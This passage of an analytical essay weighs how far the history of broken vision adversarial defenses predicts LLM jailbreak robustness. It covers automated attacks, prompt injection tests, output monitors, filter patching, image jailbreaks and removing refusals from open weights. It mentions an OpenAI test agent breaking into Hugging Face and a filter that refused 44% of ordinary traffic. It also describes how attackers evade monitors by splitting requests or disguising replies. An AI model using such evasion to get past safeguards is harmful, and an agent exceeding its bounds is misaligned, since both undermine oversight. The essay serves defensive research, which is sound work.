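AI can help with repairs too. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) compares how well AI agents exploit and fix flaws in five software environments. Whether they were better at exploiting or fixing depended on the system, the environment and the kind of flaw. A repair could stop the original attack but fail against the next one, as patches for jailbreaks sometimes do.

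### What cheap attacks do for honest testing

Most language model defenses have faced only generic attacks, as Nasr and colleagues point out, partly because designing an attack for each defense takes an expert's time. If an agent can do this for a few dollars, developers can test a defense before publishing it, and reviewers can repeat the test. An agent might have caught the bugs in Sabre, for example.

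For a hosted model, cheap testing by AI agents may help a careful developer more than an attacker. The developer can test the system with full access and no account limits, then fix what the agents find before release. For an open-weight model, the attacker has the advantage because they can keep attacking the same weights with newer agents.

Cheap automated tests could also create false confidence. Suppose 90% of new defenses are weak and an agent breaks 40% of the weak ones, which is roughly the rate the 2025 agents achieved. If the agent fails to break a defense, the probability that the defense is sound rises only from 10% to 16%. If the agent could break 95% of weak defenses, the probability would rise to 69%. Testers therefore need to know how often their agent breaks defenses that experts have already broken.

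*APEX* (2026), which presents a defense for AI agents, reports that an automated attacker called AutoDojo did little better than the original attacks in one setting. The paper leaves that setting out of its adaptive tests because AutoDojo put so little pressure on the defense there. This was sensible, since a weak attack would have made the defense look better than the evidence justified.

*AgentDyn* (2026) reports that hand-designed adaptive prompt injections succeeded only 2.1% of the time on GPT-5 Mini, 5.6% on GPT-5.1 and 3.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It concludes that attack research lags behind defense. But Nasr and colleagues' automated search had already succeeded in 75% of scenarios on GPT-5 Mini with no added defense. The two tests used different tasks, which may explain part of the gap, but the attacks in *AgentDyn* were probably much weaker.

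Generating more attacks for training doesn't necessarily make a model more robust. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training on more AI-written prompt injections left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times over. Developers should therefore count how many different weaknesses an automated attacker finds, not how many successful prompts it produces.

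Testing a defense against attacks tailored to it is still far from routine. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026) reviews three earlier defenses for agents that browse the web. One team had tried a single fixed instruction aimed at its guard model, another had tested only text-based adaptive attacks, and the third hadn't considered tailored attacks.

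## Where the comparison with vision holds and where it fails

In February 2025, two position papers compared language model defenses with earlier vision defenses. Rando and colleagues warned that another decade of work might produce no meaningful progress. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that researchers risked repeating the mistakes made in vision research. The best-protected language models have since become much harder to break, so some of the comparison needs revising.

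### Why language models could be harder to defend

Vision defenders could all train against the same set of changes, those within the 8/255 limit, but jailbreaks have no equivalent limit. Adversarial training and proofs, the two approaches that held up in vision, therefore have a weaker basis here. According to Rando and colleagues, developers can still use training on known attacks, training against disturbances to the model's internal numbers, separate filters, and random changes to the input. Nobody can calculate how much security any of these provides.

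Automated attacks on text have also been weak, which makes tests unreliable. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) describes tests of two published attacks on GPT-2, an older model, in cases where a brute-force search had already found a successful input. The better attack found one in only 11.1% of tests, or 30.6% when it could change ten times as many tokens. The next month, another team published GCG, an attack that worked on the leading chatbots of the time.

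Skilled people did better at attacking language models, partly through persuasion, but a developer can't have a crowd of them supply attacks throughout training. Language models were therefore never trained against anything like the attacks that Mądry and colleagues used on images.

This argument is weaker now than in early 2025, because AI agents have written better attack algorithms and the UK AI Security Institute has automated the search for universal jailbreaks. Better attacks will probably make existing defenses look worse at first, but they also give developers more useful training data.

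Rando and colleagues thought models might be getting better at resisting typical attacks, but they saw hardly any progress against the worst ones. Since then, skilled attackers have needed more hours to break models, which is progress, though they still succeed. Companies also change their models without notice, so outsiders often can't repeat an old attack on the system it was designed for.

Jailbreaks are easier to defend against than adversarial images in one respect, but only on topics that few people have a good reason to ask about. An image classifier should say "guacamole" when it sees guacamole but not when it sees a cat, so the right answer depends on the picture. A language model should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the context, so it can always refuse. However, an attacker can split a dangerous request into harmless-looking questions, and refusing more often also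 blocks legitimate requests. Anthropic's 2025 prototype turned away 44% of ordinary traffic.

### Whether better testing would help

Schwinn and colleagues blame much of the slow progress in vision on researchers who pursued benchmark scores without testing carefully. They recommend smaller problems with clear answers. For example, researchers could test whether an attack makes a model use slurs, which a simple program can detect. They could also train a model to withhold a key unless the user enters a hidden phrase. Testers would then know that a successful input exists, as with the errors that Zimmermann and colleagues planted in image classifiers. Schwinn and colleagues also want public leaderboards and open models that don't change between tests.

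They acknowledge that simple tests can miss real threats. Some jailbreaks that worked on most leading models were plain rewordings that people found and automated attacks missed. They also predicted that outsiders would rarely re-test published defenses, because attacks took so much time and computing power. Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve defenses eight months later, so that prediction was at least partly wrong.

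Vision gives another reason not to expect too much from better testing. AutoAttack and RobustBench appeared in 2020 and made false claims much easier to catch, but the record for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose only about 9 points over the next five years. Bad testing therefore doesn't explain why sound vision defenses improved so slowly, though it does explain why so many others failed.

### What a company can do after release

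A company that runs a chatbot can use monitoring, patches and account bans, none of which protected the published vision defenses. It can also check the model's replies. Schwinn and colleagues note that this had no real equivalent in vision, because a classifier outputs only a label. If an attack makes a classifier answer "ostrich", no one can tell from the label alone that it is wrong. Instructions for making a weapon are usually recognizable, unless the attacker gets the model to disguise them.

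An attacker also needs much more from a language model than one wrong label. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave said that the model has to understand a harmful request and go along with it for thousands of tokens without any monitor noticing. Suppose a monitor catches only 3% of harmful exchanges, and a project needs 100 of them. If each exchange has an independent chance of being caught, the chance of at least one alert is

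$$1 - 0.97^{100} \approx 95\%$$

But a disguise that gets past the monitor once may get past it every time, in which case later exchanges are no riskier for the attacker than the first. Developers therefore want several monitors that miss different attacks. Gleave estimates that any one good layer might catch 80% of attacks or more, but that extra layers add less because they tend to miss the same attacks. Probes can increase this overlap because they all read the main model's internal activity. If he could have only one layer, he would choose a monitor that reads the model's reasoning as well as its reply, because even a jailbroken model's reasoning usually shows what it is about to do.

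An attacker also needs the model's help to be correct, and the evidence conflicts on how much jailbreaks damage a model's answers. Gleave cites a study by Nikolić, Tramèr and others in which accuracy fell by up to 92%, and newer work by Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic that found almost no loss in recent models. Anthropic's filter tests found large losses, but from attacks that made the model disguise its replies. Perhaps the losses depend mostly on whether a filter forces the attacker to have the replies disguised. If so, developers can't rely on these losses for protection when their filters are weak.

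Account bans are the weakest of these measures for now. Anthropic doesn't allow customers in China, yet Gleave says everyone he knows there has a Claude account through resellers. He suggests requiring a deposit of perhaps $500 for access to the newest model, which would make it expensive to keep opening new accounts.

### How much quick patches help

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested whether a developer could block a whole type of jailbreak after seeing one example. They used six types of attack on three models, each protected by an input filter. Their best method worked like this:

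1. Take one successful jailbreak of each type.
2. Have a language model write 1,000 variations of it, aimed at other harmful requests.
3. Retrain the filter on these variations and on ordinary requests.
4. Set the filter's threshold so that it refuses about as many ordinary requests as before.

Afterward, the attack success rate was 99.6% lower for new attacks of the same types and 93.6% lower for modified versions, so about one in 16 of the modified attacks that would have worked before still did. Averaged over both kinds of test, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time when the team retrained the filter only on the original examples, and 1.3% of the time when it used all 1,000 variations.

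The modified attacks still belonged to the six types that the filter had seen, so the experiment doesn't show whether a patch would stop a new type. The team also prepared the test attacks in advance and didn't adapt them to the retrained filter. Static attacks and training on known attacks are both among the warning signs from vision. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that people who understand the method might find ways around it.

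Patching can still help against new types of attack by limiting how long each one lasts. Suppose a team of attackers needs $h$ days to find a jailbreak, the company needs $w$ days to notice and block it, and the attackers then start over. The share of time during which they have a working jailbreak is

$$\frac{w}{h+w}$$

In an invented example where attackers need 14 days to find a new jailbreak, they have a working one 12.5% of the time if the company takes 2 days to patch, and 50% of the time if it takes 14 days to patch. Nobody patches a published vision defense, so attackers who need 14 days to break one have a working attack from the fourteenth day on. Careful attackers could also use a jailbreak rarely enough that the company takes months to notice.

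A patch also comes too late if the first successful use does serious damage. Peng and colleagues say that rapid response works best when each failure does little harm by itself. It is therefore better suited to stopping a weapons project that needs months of help than a cyberattack that needs one piece of code.

### Gleave's case for the defender

Gleave has worked on adversarial robustness for about a decade and spent much of that time arguing that attackers had the advantage. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he now thinks the problem is "defense dominant" when an attacker needs detailed help over many exchanges. His main reasons are that defenders can combine several kinds of protection and that the attacker has to keep getting useful answers throughout the exchanges.

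He says his team needs on the order of weeks to find a universal jailbreak in the best-defended models. He compares these jailbreaks to zero-days, software flaws the maker doesn't yet know about. An attacker can exploit one quietly for a while, but heavy use gets it noticed and fixed. He thinks this is enough to deter some terrorist groups, but probably not a government or a rich criminal gang.

This is an expert's judgment rather than a measurement, but it deserves some weight because Gleave changed his mind and his organization regularly breaks these systems. His claim is also narrow, since he is much more pessimistic about requests that could serve either attack or defense, which are common in cybersecurity. After an OpenAI test agent broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, investigators had to use an open-weight model because the closed ones refused to help them analyze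 the attack. Companies will have to allow many such requests, including some from attackers.

### When the input is a picture

Vision's record applies most directly to language models that accept images. The researchers who found in 2023 that text attacks were weak also tried altering images, using much the same methods that work on classifiers. These attacks made Mini GPT-4 and LLaMA Adapter, two early models of this kind, produce toxic text every time.

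Commercial models are still vulnerable to small image changes. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, altered photographs so that a model would describe a different scene of their choosing. They made the changes using three public image models, without querying the commercial ones. The table gives average success rates on six commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, for their attack and an earlier one that used the same public models.

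| Largest change to any pixel value | Attack from 2025 | Attack from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 14.7% | 47.7% |
| 12/255 | 34.3% | 67.3% |
| 16/255 | 46.2% | 81.4% |

Someone who relied on the 2025 attack would have thought these models far more robust than they are. More reasoning didn't reliably make them more robust. On GPT-5.5, the attack success rate was 64% with no reasoning and 70% with a lot of it.

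Most of these errors are wrong descriptions, not jailbreaks, but they matter when a company uses a language model to screen pictures. Nie and colleagues altered violent, sexual and other unsafe images and asked two models whether the images were safe. The share caught fell from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. The output here is again just a label, so the company can't tell from the reply that the model got it wrong.

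Image jailbreaks have been harder to transfer. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 open models. An image designed to jailbreak a particular model always worked on it, and jailbreaking eight models with one image took about as many steps as jailbreaking a single model. But these images had little or no effect on other models unless those models were nearly identical to the ones the images were designed for.

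Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer an explanation. All language models read the same words, but each arranges its internal numbers differently. In many of these systems, a picture reaches the language model as a set of internal numbers, so an image jailbreak depends on one model's arrangement. In their simplest case, two networks always give the same answers, but the second has randomly rotated the first one's $H$ internal numbers. An attack on those numbers then keeps, on average, only this fraction of its strength:

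$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

For 4,096 internal numbers, that is about 1.2%, and half the time the attack pushes in the wrong direction. The attack by Nie and colleagues probably transfers better because it changes what the picture seems to show, which different image models represent in similar ways. But closed models may not stay protected from image jailbreaks, since *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports some that transfer.

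Defenses from vision also carry over. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) built language models around image encoders that were adversarially trained at large scale. Under strong attacks, these models were 11.7 points more accurate at answering questions about images than models with earlier robust encoders, and produced less toxic text in response to image jailbreaks. Adversarially training a model with an ordinary encoder made the model perform worse, even on unaltered images.

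Malik and colleagues also found that randomly transforming each picture made an ordinary model about as robust as the specially trained ones. But their attacker didn't know about the transformations. Vision researchers have been defeating this kind of defense since 2018 by averaging over the random choices, so an attacker who did know could probably defeat this one too.

The record of broken vision defenses is a good guide to how easily an attacker can change how a model interprets an image. It is a weaker guide to jailbreaks on a hosted chatbot, because the company can still check the chatbot's output.

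### When anyone can download the model

Companies that release a model's weights give up all the advantages of hosting it. Attackers also get exact gradients for text and pictures, which puts the model in the same position as every published vision defense.

Open-weight language models are harder to defend than image classifiers because attackers can benefit from retraining them. Someone who wants help with a weapon can remove a model's refusals and use the dangerous knowledge that is still there. Allowing retraining in a robustness test of an image classifier would make no sense, since the attacker could simply teach it to give wrong answers.

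Some researchers are trying to build models that resist this kind of retraining. Rando and colleagues expect these defenses to be harder to test than image defenses, because an attacker can change the model's weights as well as its input, and a model often has a thousand times more weights than input values. They report that attacks that change both have already broken many of these defenses.

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, as OpenAI did for its gpt-oss models. Gleave is most optimistic about this approach in the short term. An attacker would then have to teach the model the missing material, which takes far more data and computing power than removing refusals. Vision researchers had no comparable option, because an image classifier's weakness isn't knowledge that can be left out. But filtering works better for specialized biology than for hacking,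 which relies on the same skills as ordinary programming.

Gleave expects that if every US company adopted the best protections, the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models.

### How each point moves the forecast

The table shows how far each similarity or difference should move a forecast that starts by assuming jailbreaks will follow the vision record. The ratings are judgments based on the evidence above. "Lower" means less robustness than the vision record alone would suggest, and "higher" means more.

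| Feature | Like vision? | Effect on the forecast | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers overstate new defenses | Yes | None on the long-run level, but early claims deserve little trust | None |
| Attackers can write anything | No | Lower, mainly because experts will keep finding some attack | Strong |
| Success is hard to define | No | Lower, because developers can't easily tell what works | Weak |
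| Automated text attacks have been weak | No | Lower, because past tests overstated robustness and attacks are improving | Moderate |
| Refusing is always safe | No | Higher on topics that few people need, such as dangerous biology | Weak |
| Companies can check replies | No | Higher, mainly by raising the hours needed for a break | Strong |
| Attackers need long, correct help | No | Higher for weapons, hardly at all for cyberattacks | Moderate |
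| Companies can patch filters and ban accounts | No | Higher, by shortening the useful life of a jailbreak | Moderate |
| Models accept pictures | Yes | None for image screening, and slightly lower for hosted chatbots because attackers get another way in | Weak |
| Anyone can download and retrain the model | Partly | Lower, because the attacker can also remove refusals | Very strong, for open weights only |

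One shouldn't simply add these ratings up, because checking replies, patching and banning accounts all depend on the company keeping control of the model. If someone stole the weights, the company would lose all three at once.
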